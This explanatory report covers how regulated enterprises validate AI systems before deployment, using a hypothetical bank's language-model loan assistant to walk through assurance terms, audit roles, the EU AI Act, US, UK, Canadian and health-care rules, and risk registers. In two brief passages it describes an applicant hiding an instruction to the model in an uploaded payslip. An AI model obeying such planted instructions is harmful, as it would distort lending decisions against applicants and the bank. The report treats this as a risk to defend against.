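# Validating AI systems before deployment in regulated enterprises: assurance cases and the records auditors expect

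## What has to be shown before an AI system goes live, and to whom?

Pre-deployment validation is how an organisation establishes that an AI system is fit for a particular use before relying on it. In banks, insurers, hospitals and other regulated organisations, this work ends in a decision by a named person or committee. It also leaves records that other people use, sometimes years later, to judge whether the decision was justified at the time. The practice is older than current AI systems. US bank supervisors issued guidance on managing the risks of statistical models in 2011, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written with two other agencies, now replaces it. Much of the vocabulary is even older and comes from accountancy and product certification.

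The *AI RMF Core* (2023) is the central chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under it, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its intended purposes and whether deployment should proceed. A system can achieve its purposes and still not be deployed if the risk remaining after all the safeguards is more than the organisation is willing to accept.

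*Guideline E-23*, from OSFI, Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, divides the work among separate roles. A developer builds and documents the model, a reviewer examines its soundness and performance, and an approver, often a committee, has the authority to allow its use after considering the reviewer's findings. Validation normally comes before first use. The Federal Reserve allows exceptions, such as for an urgent business need, but then expects the bank to tell those affected about the model's limitations and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

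### An example: the loan assistant

A hypothetical bank buys access to a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to text, to help with applications for consumer loans. For each application, the bank's software sends the model the application form, the applicant's payslips and bank statements, a credit bureau report, the relevant pages of the bank's lending policy, and a fixed set of written instructions (the prompt). The model returns a one-page summary and a recommendation to approve the application, decline it, or refer it for fuller review. A credit officer reads both and decides. The vendor runs the model on its own machines, does not disclose the model's training data or inner workings, and replaces the model with a newer version from time to time.

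This loan assistant could fail in several ways. The summary may omit an existing debt or include an income that appears in none of the documents. The recommendations may be harsher for some groups of applicants than for others with the same finances. An applicant may hide an instruction to the model in an uploaded payslip. Officers under time pressure may stop opening the documents and follow the recommendation, making the human decision a formality. These failures would harm applicants through unjust refusals or debts they cannot repay, and the bank through credit losses and legal claims.

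The approval covers only the use of this system to summarise and make recommendations on consumer loans, with an officer making the decision. It would not cover small-business loans if the bank later extended the system to them. The Federal Reserve treats such an extension as a source of added risk that calls for further analysis and a review of the existing controls.

### Validation, assurance, audit, certification

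*Validation* is the check that a system is fit for its intended use, which is different from checking that its builders followed the specification. A loan assistant could do everything its specification lists and still be unfit because the specification omitted joint applications. NIST takes its definition from the quality-management standard ISO 9000, in which validation is confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. The international vocabulary for this field, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), gives a weaker definition, under which validation confirms only "plausibility" for such a use. It reserves "truthfulness" for *verification*, which can concern results already obtained. For example, a statement that a test in March produced a certain error rate is true or false, while a prediction that the assistant will serve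 credit officers well next year can only be well or badly supported.

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines *assurance* as the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process or organisation. It differs from ordinary testing because it includes communication, which is meant to give people who did not run the tests good grounds for confidence.

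In ISO/IEC vocabulary, *conformity assessment* means demonstrating that an object meets specified requirements. It includes testing, inspection, validation and certification. *Certification* is a formal statement that the object meets the requirements, made by a third party who is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user. If the supplier makes that statement about its own product, it is only a *declaration*. An *audit* is a process of gathering relevant information and evaluating it objectively against requirements the auditor knew beforehand.

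Authors do not use these last words consistently, and "audit" causes the most trouble. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) found that people in Britain use the word for two different activities. A compliance audit began as the checking of financial statements and now extends to areas such as tax and data protection. In a bias audit, which comes from social science, the auditor submits inputs to a system and studies what it returns. A loan assistant could pass one and fail the other, but a bank that reports an "audit" of it could mean either that someone checked whether staff followed the approval policy, or that someone ran matched applications through the model and compared the recommendations.

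Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish audit from assurance more sharply. They use "audit" for an examination of a system's outcomes, usually done after deployment and aimed at finding faults. Assurance also covers the processes that led to those outcomes, runs throughout development and is more constructive. They count audit as one large element of assurance, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) likewise treats auditing as one specialism within a wider assurance profession. But internal auditors, the largest group of working auditors, spend much of their time on processes, which Kim and colleagues would class as assurance, so the proposed distinction does not match how these auditors use the terms. The broad ISO/IEC sense of "audit", which covers both systems and processes, is safer, provided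 that anyone who reports an audit also names what the auditor examined and against which requirements.

### The three lines

Most regulated firms divide their internal work on risk into three lines. *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), published by the risk software vendor Protecht, traces the idea to financial services, where the UK regulator noted in 2003 that many firms already had "three lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international association, popularised the model in 2013, dropped the word "defence" from its name in 2020 and reissued the model in July 2026 with its core unchanged.

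The IIA's *What Boards Need to Know About ERM Oversight* (2026) describes three lines. The first is the managers who run the business and manage its risks, the second is the risk and compliance functions that oversee those risks, and the third is internal audit, which gives independent assurance and advice. For the loan assistant, the consumer lending department and its developers own the system and are responsible for anything that goes wrong with it. A model risk team that had no part in building the system validates it. Internal audit later examines whether the lending department and the model risk team did their jobs. According to Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, internal auditors may advise but may not take over management's decisions, and reporting to the board protects them from pressure.

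The Federal Reserve uses the term *effective challenge* for critical analysis by people with the expertise to understand the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. If a junior validator finds that the assistant omits debts, but the head of lending can overrule the finding without giving a reason, the validator has the expertise and independence but not the standing. The agencies add that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how a bank arranges its departments.

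The boundaries between the three lines also shift in practice. In a North American survey reported by The IIA, 34% of heads of internal audit in 2025 were also responsible for their organisation's risk management programme, which is second-line work. The IIA's *Statements of Position* accept such combinations where safeguards protect the auditors' independence. Protecht considers the safeguards sensible but doubts that they resolve every concern about people reviewing their own work. Even when the three lines function well, they do not provide outside scrutiny. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, an internal audit is a first-party activity even if the firm hires a consultant to do it, because the consultant acts on the firm's behalf and under its control.

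### The records and how they connect

Six records carry most of the weight.

| Record | What it holds | For the loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Every model and AI system in development or use, with enough detail to see its risks | Owner, vendor, model version, stated use |
| Risk register | Risks with their owners, ratings, controls and remaining exposure | "Summary omits an existing debt", owned by the head of consumer lending |
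| Test report | What testers ran, on which data and which version, and the results | Omission rate on a sample of past applications |
| Model card | A structured summary of intended use, test results and limits | The vendor's card for the model and the bank's own for the assistant |
| Assurance case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system has a stated property in a stated setting | The argument that officers can rely on the summaries for consumer loans |
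| Approval | The signed decision, its conditions and the residual risk accepted | Consumer loans only, with a review after any change of version |

These documents are most useful when they are linked. Suppose the risk register lists the omission of debts from summaries as a risk, and the control is a panel on the officer's screen that shows debts taken straight from the credit bureau. The test report should then state how often the summary omits a debt and how often officers notice when it does. The model card should state any kind of document for which the omission rate is worse. The assurance case cites those results to support its claim about the summaries, and a named approver accepts any remaining risk. When the vendor changes the model, the bank can use the links to find the tests run on the old version and the claims that rely on them. Readers can also use the links to find gaps,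 where a risk in the register has no test, and wasted effort, where no claim relies on a test.

NIST also asks organisations to document risks that are hard to measure, so that a number left out by choice does not look like an oversight. BRG's *Why Audit-Ready AI Starts with Governance*, a paper from a consultancy with services to sell, recommends writing records when decisions are made rather than reconstructing them afterwards. The advice is sound because a justification written after an incident is weak evidence of what the approver knew at the time of the decision.

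### Who reads the records

Most readers begin with similar questions, such as those BRG lists: who approved the deployment and by what process, which controls are in place and whether anyone has tested them, and who is accountable for the outcomes. Readers differ in what they can insist on seeing and what they are entitled to conclude.

*Internal audit* has the closest access, since it works inside the bank and answers to the board. It would not normally repeat the validation. The Federal Reserve describes internal audit's task as judging whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff carry out the policies. Its conclusion is therefore about the bank's controls, which the board can act on, and only indirectly about the assistant. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) quotes a professional standard that requires internal auditors to coordinate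 with other assurance providers and consider relying on their work.

A *certification body* assesses an organisation at the organisation's invitation. It can ask for whatever the standard and the contract call for, and its leverage is the power to withhold the certificate, or later suspend or withdraw it. It concludes that the organisation meets specified requirements within a stated scope, which deserves close reading. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, covers the policies, roles and processes by which a bank governs its AI, not whether the loan assistant summarises accurately. ISO/IEC also note that a statement of conformity does not by itself give a legal guarantee. Certifiers in turn need accreditation, in which another body vouches for them. UKAS, the British accreditation body, has been developing a scheme for those that certify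 against ISO/IEC 42001.

A *supervisor* is the public authority that oversees the firm and has a legal right of access to it. It judges whether the firm complies with the law and is soundly managed, and it can compel changes. Its published guidance may be less binding than a newcomer would expect. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies write that departing from their model guidance will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism, although they may act on unsafe or unsound practices resulting from poor management of model risk. Their guidance also excludes generative AI, such as the loan assistant. By contrast, OSFI's *Backgrounder* explains that from May 2027 the Canadian guideline will apply to every type of model, whatever the technology.

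A *customer* can demand what it negotiates into a contract, and it can walk away before signing. It decides only whether to rely on the system. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the British technology trade body techUK, reports that investors now require assurance evidence and that insurers consider it when deciding on cover. The bank is also a customer, and it reads the vendor's records much as others read its own. It may meet resistance, since the UK government found that firms under audit often withhold information, citing commercial confidentiality.

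The *external financial auditor* instead checks whether the bank's accounts are accurate, and can ask for records that bear on the figures. The loan assistant matters to the accounts if its recommendations change the quality of the loans and so the bank's expected losses. A pattern of unfair refusals might barely affect the figures, so a clean opinion on the accounts is poor evidence that the assistant treats applicants fairly.

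### Why a language model is harder to validate than a formula

Banks have long scored applicants with formulas. A simple scorecard multiplies each attribute of the applicant by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The bank approves an applicant if the score S reaches a set threshold. A validator can read the weights and check whether each makes sense, recompute any score by hand, and later compare predicted with actual defaults. If the scorecard uses ten attributes with five bands each, there are 5¹⁰ possible applicant profiles, just under ten million, and a computer can score them all.

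None of this applies neatly to the loan assistant. Its input is free text and scanned documents, and nobody can list every possible input. Testers can compare its recommendation, which is one of three words, with past decisions. But its summary is open-ended, so it can be wrong in ways that no one listed beforehand, and two equally good summaries may share few phrases. The Federal Reserve defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. A summary is not an estimate, and no later event, such as a default, shows whether it was right.

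The bank also has no complete specification to validate the system against, because nobody can write down the correct summary for every future application. It has to write partial requirements, for instance that every debt in the bureau report appears in the summary, and rely for the rest on the judgement of experienced officers, who will sometimes disagree. The quality of the validation therefore depends heavily on how well the bank chooses those requirements.

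The loan assistant's behaviour can also change. BRG notes that generative AI is probabilistic, unlike traditional deterministic software, so the same loan application may get different answers on different runs. A reworded prompt or a new version from the vendor can change the recommendations too. The bank is therefore validating a particular combination of model version, prompt, settings and supporting software, and the evidence starts to go out of date when any of them changes. According to the letter accompanying OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, financial firms in Canada asked how anyone can approve modifications to a self-learning model that is always changing, and the supervisor replied that each institution should set its own criteria for a material change. The loan assistant does not learn from the bank's applications, but the bank has to make much the same decision about its vendor's updates.

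The difference between the loan assistant and a scorecard is partly one of degree. Scorecards also make errors the bank cannot observe, because it never learns whether an applicant it declined would have repaid. Validators of complex statistical models already work without a theory they can inspect. Where theory is impractical, the Federal Reserve suggests comparison with other models or measures of interpretability, which trace which inputs drive an output. It also acknowledges that a vendor may withhold code, data and methodology, but says the principles of model risk management still apply. The loan assistant presents all these difficulties at once, and the bank has to rely mostly on its own tests because it can inspect so little else.

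## Which rules require validation before use, and what records do they name?

Where the bank lends determines how much of that testing it must do and what it must record. From December 2027, EU law will require providers to show, before first use, that a system such as the loan assistant meets a fixed list of requirements. US bank supervisors describe validation as sound practice but do not make it an enforceable duty, and their main guidance does not cover language models. Health care is subject to product-safety rules, and the English rules are unusual in requiring a safety case by name.

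### The EU AI Act: dates and scope

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, takes effect in stages, and its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them because, according to its preamble, technical standards and national authorities were delayed. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include consumer lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

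A system that goes into service before its compliance date is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly. The preamble ties this grace period to a design that "remains unchanged", but the regulation does not list the changes that would end it. If the bank launched the loan assistant in mid-2027, none of the high-risk duties would apply at launch, but they might all apply once the vendor released a new model version in 2028. A bank relying on the grace period therefore needs a dated record of the system's first use and every later change.

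The loan assistant is high-risk because its purpose falls under point 5(b) of Annex III, which covers systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this point as a significant focus for banks. Fraud detection is exempt. Lending to companies is also exempt because a company is not a natural person, but lending to sole traders is covered.

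Law firms' readings of the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification suggest that a bank's obvious arguments for avoiding the classification would fail. According to Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement has no effect on classification because it does not change the system's purpose, so having a credit officer make the final decision would not help. William Fry reads the draft as covering creditworthiness systems whatever other functions they have, so a system that produces summaries as well as a recommendation would still be covered. Gowling WLG says a firm cannot avoid the classification by breaking a system into modules. The final guidelines could still differ.

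Article 6(3) of the act exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they only prepare material for a human assessment. But the exemption never covers profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including their economic situation. A recommendation to decline a loan based on payslips and bank statements is hard to describe as anything but profiling. A simpler tool that only copied figures from payslips into a form would have a stronger case for exemption. Its provider would still have to document the assessment beforehand, and the European Union has kept the authorities' right to request this documentation.

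### How a bank becomes the provider

Most of the act's duties fall on the provider, and when a bank buys a model, the provider is usually the bank rather than the vendor. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the act, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. In the example, the bank wrote the prompt, built the software that gathers the documents and set the system's purpose. It is therefore the provider as well as the deployer, because it developed an AI system from the model it bought.

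Under Article 25, the bank would also become the provider if it changed the purpose of a finished general system so that the system became high-risk. It would do this, for example, by licensing a general office assistant and telling its credit officers to paste loan applications into it. The vendor would be the provider only if it sold a product for assessing consumer loans under its own name, and the bank would still replace it as provider by rebranding or substantially modifying that product.

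A bank in this position has to document a model it did not build. Under the 2026 amendments, the vendor, as the original provider, must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A separate paragraph requires a high-risk provider and its suppliers, including suppliers of models, to agree in writing on the information and access needed for compliance, and it has no such exception. It is unclear how the two paragraphs fit together when a vendor rules out high-risk use and a bank builds on its model anyway. The amendments also provide that breaching either paragraph can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so both vendors and banks have a reason to settle the point in the contract.

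### What the provider must have ready

Article 9, on risk management, contains the requirement closest to validation in the ordinary sense. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse, adopt measures against them, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the system against predefined metrics and thresholds before putting it into service. For the loan assistant, the bank might decide before running the test that summaries may omit a debt in at most one application in 500. The act does not set this limit. A bank that chose one in 20 would still meet the requirement to define a threshold in advance, but it would have to defend its judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable.

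Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and testing data. It is unclear how this applies to a bank that builds on someone else's trained model, but the bank at least controls its own test data. To test whether the assistant is harsher on applicants of one ethnic group, the bank needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which is sensitive personal data. The 2026 amendments added Article 4a, which permits providers to process such data to test for bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The bank must control access to the data and delete it afterwards, and its records of processing must explain why the use was strictly necessary.

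Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities what they need to assess it. Annex IV sets the minimum contents under nine headings. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

| Annex IV heading | What the bank would file for the loan assistant |
|---|---|
| General description | Purpose, software and model versions, the officer's screen, instructions for use |
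| Elements and development | The bought model, the prompt and the reasons for its design, test data and metrics, dated and signed test reports, security measures |
| Operation and control | Limits, accuracy for particular groups of applicants, foreseeable failures, oversight measures |
| Performance metrics | Why the rate of omitted debts is a suitable measure of a summary |
| Risk management | How the bank carried out the steps in Article 9 |
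| Changes | New prompts, new vendor versions |
| Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or the other solutions adopted |
| Declaration of conformity | A copy of the signed declaration |
| Post-market monitoring | The plan for collecting and reviewing experience in use |

The system must also record events automatically over its lifetime (Article 12), and the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The act does not specify which fields a credit system should log. To reconstruct a disputed refusal, the bank would need at least the documents supplied, the prompt and model versions, the output and the officer's decision. Six months is probably too short, because a borrower may complain years later.

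Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on its output, and disregard the output or stop the system. This is directly relevant to officers who follow the recommendation without opening the documents. An override button would not be enough if the screen gave them no practical way to see that the summary was wrong. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against inputs designed to cause errors, such as the hidden instruction in an uploaded payslip. The provider must state the accuracy levels in the instructions for use.

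Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures, including those for testing and validation before, during and after development. EN 18286 is a European standard written for this duty. Under the act, banks fulfil most of Article 17 by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial law, but they must still meet its requirements on risk management, post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents.

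The last step before launch is conformity assessment. The European Union notes that, among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently involve a notified body, an independent assessor designated by the state. So the bank follows an internal procedure for the loan assistant. It checks that its quality management system complies, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that it built the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking, registers the system in an EU database, and keeps the documentation for ten years.

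The bank therefore both writes and judges the evidence. Outsiders see the file only if an authority asks for it, normally the supervisor that already oversees the bank. Bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain it, but since the 2026 amendments they must go through that authority. How well the regime works depends on how honestly the bank examines its own file and whether the authority ever asks for it.

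### The deployer's duties and the fundamental rights impact assessment

As the deployer, the bank must meet the duties in Article 26. It must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, ensure the input data it controls are relevant, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the bank must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace, and tell applicants that a high-risk system plays a part in decisions about them.

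Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The provision, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and anyone deploying a system under point 5(b) or 5(c) of Annex III. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, in the act's preamble, gives banking and insurance entities as examples.

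The assessment has six parts. For the loan assistant, the bank would describe the lending process in which officers use it, how long and how often they will use it, and the groups of people it is likely to affect. The bank would then set out the specific risks of harm to those groups, arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if a risk materialises, including how applicants can complain. The bank sends the results to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment when any of these elements changes.

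The assessment partly overlaps with the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law requires for risky uses of personal data. The 2026 amendments let a deployer refer to that document or copy parts of it, and the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the act, is to supply a questionnaire as a template. This will save work, but it also makes it easier to present a privacy document as an assessment of other harms, such as the unfair refusal of an applicant with an irregular income, which involves no breach of privacy.

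The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers, deployers and experts for a report on high-risk AI. It found that many of those who develop, sell and use such systems do not know how to assess the risks to fundamental rights systematically (FRA, 2025). Interviews cannot show how common the problem is, but they suggest that a completed template will be weak evidence of a competent assessment for some time. The penalty for skipping the Article 27 assessment is also less certain than for the other duties. It depends on national law, because Article 27 is not on the list of duties to which the act attaches its €15 million ceiling.

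### US banking: SR 26-2

SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's revised guidance on model risk, is dated 17 April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on which many banks built their validation departments, and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The agencies expect it to be relevant mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models.

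The amount of work a bank must do on a model depends on the model's *materiality*, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output, for example the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is how important the model's use is, so a model that serves a regulatory requirement generally ranks higher. The bank considers materiality together with the model's inherent risk, which grows with its complexity, assumptions and the weaknesses of its data. For an immaterial model, the bank may need to do little more than identify it, monitor its performance and notice if it becomes material.

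The guidance divides validation into three components, which are easiest to follow for the scorecard that the bank used before the loan assistant:

- *Conceptual soundness* is whether the design makes sense. The validator examines why the developers chose these attributes and this data, and what evidence they had for the weights.
- *Outcomes analysis* compares outputs with what happened. If the scorecard predicted that 40 of every 1,000 borrowers in a band would default and 70 did, the validator has to explain the gap, and the bank may have to recalibrate the model.
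- *Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

Validation generally comes before first use, apart from the exception for urgent needs described above. SR 11-7, issued in 2011, called for a review of each model at least once a year, whereas the new guidance lets timing and frequency vary by model. Vendor models remain subject to validation, by the bank's own staff or by outsiders, and a bank that customises one should document and justify its adjustments. The only records the guidance names are the model inventory and documentation adequate to track recommendations, responses and exceptions.

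The FDIC, the federal deposit insurer that co-issued the guidance, confirms in its letter *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) that none of it is enforceable. But the agencies can still act against unsafe or unsound practices, so a bank that suffered heavy losses from a model it had never validated could not defend itself by saying the guidance was voluntary.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, including the loan assistant, and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce output). It adds that a bank's risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. In effect, the bank must still govern the assistant, but without an agreed method. The agencies promised a request for public information on banks' use of AI but do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

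### What US examiners look at instead

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has since filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners issued in November 2026. The title is a recent executive order's term for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, and it does not indicate a level of capability. The OCC (2026) aimed the framework mainly at generative and agentic systems and listed credit decisioning among the uses it covers.

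The framework has sixteen components, and its main idea is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. A bank may rank its systems by those consequences, by how much agency it gives them and by the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The loan assistant would probably rank fairly high, because a wrong refusal harms a customer, but lower than a system that declined applications by itself.

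Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank may document before deployment and after a material change: what the system is and is not designed to do, who may invoke it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a human must review or suspend it. The inventory may link these limits to an owner and to monitoring. The framework separates *human in the loop*, where someone, such as the credit officer, approves an output before the bank uses it, from *human on the loop*, where someone watches and can intervene in practice.

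Nearly all of these provisions use the verb "may". According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, which it describes as a resource for examiners that creates no new expectations. A prudent bank will still read it because it shows what an examiner may ask.

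*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve also now question banks about AI governance, vendor risk and the ability to switch systems off during routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes a set of questions, documents and risk tiers published by their umbrella group. Formal guidance gives a US bank no specific duty to validate the loan assistant, but the bank should expect examiners to ask how it did so.

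In US lending, Regulation B is binding and implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It requires a lender to give a refused applicant the specific reasons, so the bank must be able to say why an officer declined, even if a model made the recommendation. It also allows a credit scoring system to use an applicant's age as a predictive factor only if, among other conditions, its developers validated it by accepted statistical methods and the lender revalidates it periodically. The loan assistant would have difficulty meeting these conditions, so it would be safer for the bank to keep ages out of its input where it can.

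### The UK, Canada, Singapore and US insurers

Most of the other main supervisors define their scope more broadly than the US agencies do. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, applies to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital. Its five principles cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to mitigate model risk. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, whereas the US definition covers only those that produce quantitative estimates. A system that writes a summary with a recommendation could therefore be a model under the UK definition but not the US one. Although the statement sets expectations rather than rules, the senior manager whom each bank is asked to make responsible is individually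 accountable to the regulator.

Canada's *Guideline E-23* goes further still by covering every type of model. It calls for an inventory, a risk rating for each model, and documented review and approval before deployment, with more intensive work for models with higher risk ratings.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on proposed AI risk management guidelines for all financial institutions. The guidelines would expressly cover generative AI and agents. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. The rating would determine how much testing and validation the firm did before deployment.

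US insurers are regulated by the states. In December 2023 the state regulators' joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), adopted a model bulletin on AI. It takes effect only in states whose own regulator issues it, and about half had done so by 2025. Under the bulletin, insurers should maintain a written programme for their AI systems that includes validation, testing and checks on suppliers, and examiners may ask for the documents. The bulletin creates no new law and relies on existing statutes against unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination, which apply to an insurer's decisions however it makes them.

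### Health care

In the United States, software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment can be a medical device. If it is, federal quality rules require the manufacturer to validate the design for its intended use before releasing the product, and to keep records of the validation. Since February 2026, these rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. For most AI-enabled devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also reviews evidence before sale.

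In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on what that evidence should contain for AI-enabled device software. The draft recommended that a submission describe the device and its users, the risk assessment, the sources and handling of training and test data, the model, the validation results overall and for relevant patient subgroups, cybersecurity, and plans for monitoring. It also suggested using a model card to summarise the device for users. Manufacturers can ask the agency to approve certain future changes in advance. Such guidance is not binding, but the review is mandatory, and a manufacturer that omits the recommended evidence risks delay or refusal. Bank supervisors, by contrast, do not normally approve each lending model before use.

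England places duties on the hospital as well. NHS England's standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and its companion DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy them. Each requires a *hazard log*, which lists the ways the system could harm a patient, with the causes, rating, controls and remaining risk for each. Each also requires a *clinical safety case*, an assurance case for patient safety that the organisation presents in a report. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training, oversees and approves the work.

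NHS England's April 2025 guidance on systems that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, which are similar to the loan assistant, calls for compliance with both standards. The manufacturer would log the hazard that the notes omit an allergy, and offer test results and a review screen as controls. The hospital would then have to ask whether its doctors, with ten minutes per patient, read that screen. It cannot rely on the manufacturer's safety case alone, because the answer depends on local staffing and habits. No financial rule described here separates the two halves of the argument as clearly, although the EU's division between provider and deployer comes close.

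Both standards are mandatory in England under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. NHS England has been reviewing them, so a hospital should check which version applies before citing a clause.

| Rule | What triggers it | Records it names | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, provider | Developing a high-risk system and marketing it or putting it into service; from 2 December 2027 for lending | Risk management records, Annex IV documentation, logs, instructions for use, quality management procedures, declaration of conformity | Binding law; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
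| EU AI Act, deployer | Using a high-risk system; from the same date | Logs; for credit and for life and health insurance, a fundamental rights impact assessment | Binding law; penalties for omitting the assessment depend on national law |
| Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 | Using quantitative models, mainly at banks above $30 billion in assets; generative and agentic AI excluded | Model inventory; documentation of validation, recommendations and exceptions | Guidance, not enforceable |
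| OCC, examiner framework | Examination of a national bank's AI use | Purpose and permitted use, inventory, test and audit evidence | Resource for examiners; sets no expectations for banks |
| PRA, SS1/23 | Using models at UK banks with approved internal capital models | Inventory, model documentation, independent validation | Supervisory expectation |
| OSFI, *Guideline E-23* | Using any model at a federally regulated institution in Canada; from May 2027 | Inventory, risk rating, documented review and approval | Supervisory guideline |
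| MAS, AI risk guidelines as proposed in 2025 | Using AI at a financial institution in Singapore | AI inventory, risk assessment, test evidence | Guidelines; a breach is not itself an offence |
| NAIC, model bulletin | Using AI at an insurer in a state that has issued it | Written AI programme, validation and supplier records | Regulator's expectation, resting on binding insurance law |
| FDA device rules | Selling AI software that is a medical device | Design validation records, risk file, marketing submission | Binding law; the AI guidance is not binding |
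| NHS England, DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Making (0129) or deploying (0160) health IT in England | Hazard log, clinical safety case report | Mandatory standards under the 2012 Act |

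## How does a risk register work, and what makes an entry auditable?

A risk register can only cover systems the organisation knows it has, so the work starts with an *AI inventory*, a list of every AI system in use or development. If a system is missing from the inventory, nobody assesses, tests or approves it, and later checks are unlikely to find it because they usually start from the same list.

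### The inventory

An inventory needs a separate row for each use of a model. If the bank used the same purchased model for the loan assistant and for drafting marketing emails, the two uses would carry very different risks. Each row would list the owner, vendor, model version, stated use, the decision the system affects, the date of first use, and links to the entries in the risk register.

An inventory can miss AI systems when a vendor adds an AI feature to software the bank already owns, or when credit officers begin pasting applications into a general office assistant. An old definition can also leave systems out. For example, a US bank that lists only the models covered by SR 26-2 would omit the loan assistant, because that guidance excludes generative AI. To check that the inventory is complete, someone has to start from a different record, such as supplier invoices or software licences,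 and look for a matching row in the inventory.

The main international guidance on managing AI risk is ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023). It suggests that users of an AI system record its uses throughout its life, and that developers track how others use what they built. If contracts or intellectual property limit that tracking, the organisation should record the limits as part of its risk process.

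Some entries need only a short assessment. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), describes a brief first assessment used to decide whether a system needs a full one. An organisation that reserves full assessments for high-risk systems should write down what counts as high-risk. It is sensible to record the result in the inventory even when no full assessment is needed, since wrongly ruling one out removes the system from most later scrutiny.

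### From a risk to a decision

ISO/IEC 23894 follows the structure of ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023), the Australian edition, divides risk identification into assets, risk sources, events and outcomes, controls, and consequences. Assessment of consequences and likelihood follows. In a register, the work takes roughly this order:

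1. Identify the risk from tests, complaints, past incidents, and conversations with officers and applicants.
2. State the cause, the event and the consequence separately. A control can act on any of them, and a single label such as "bias" does not show which.
3. Rate the likelihood and severity as they would be without the control.
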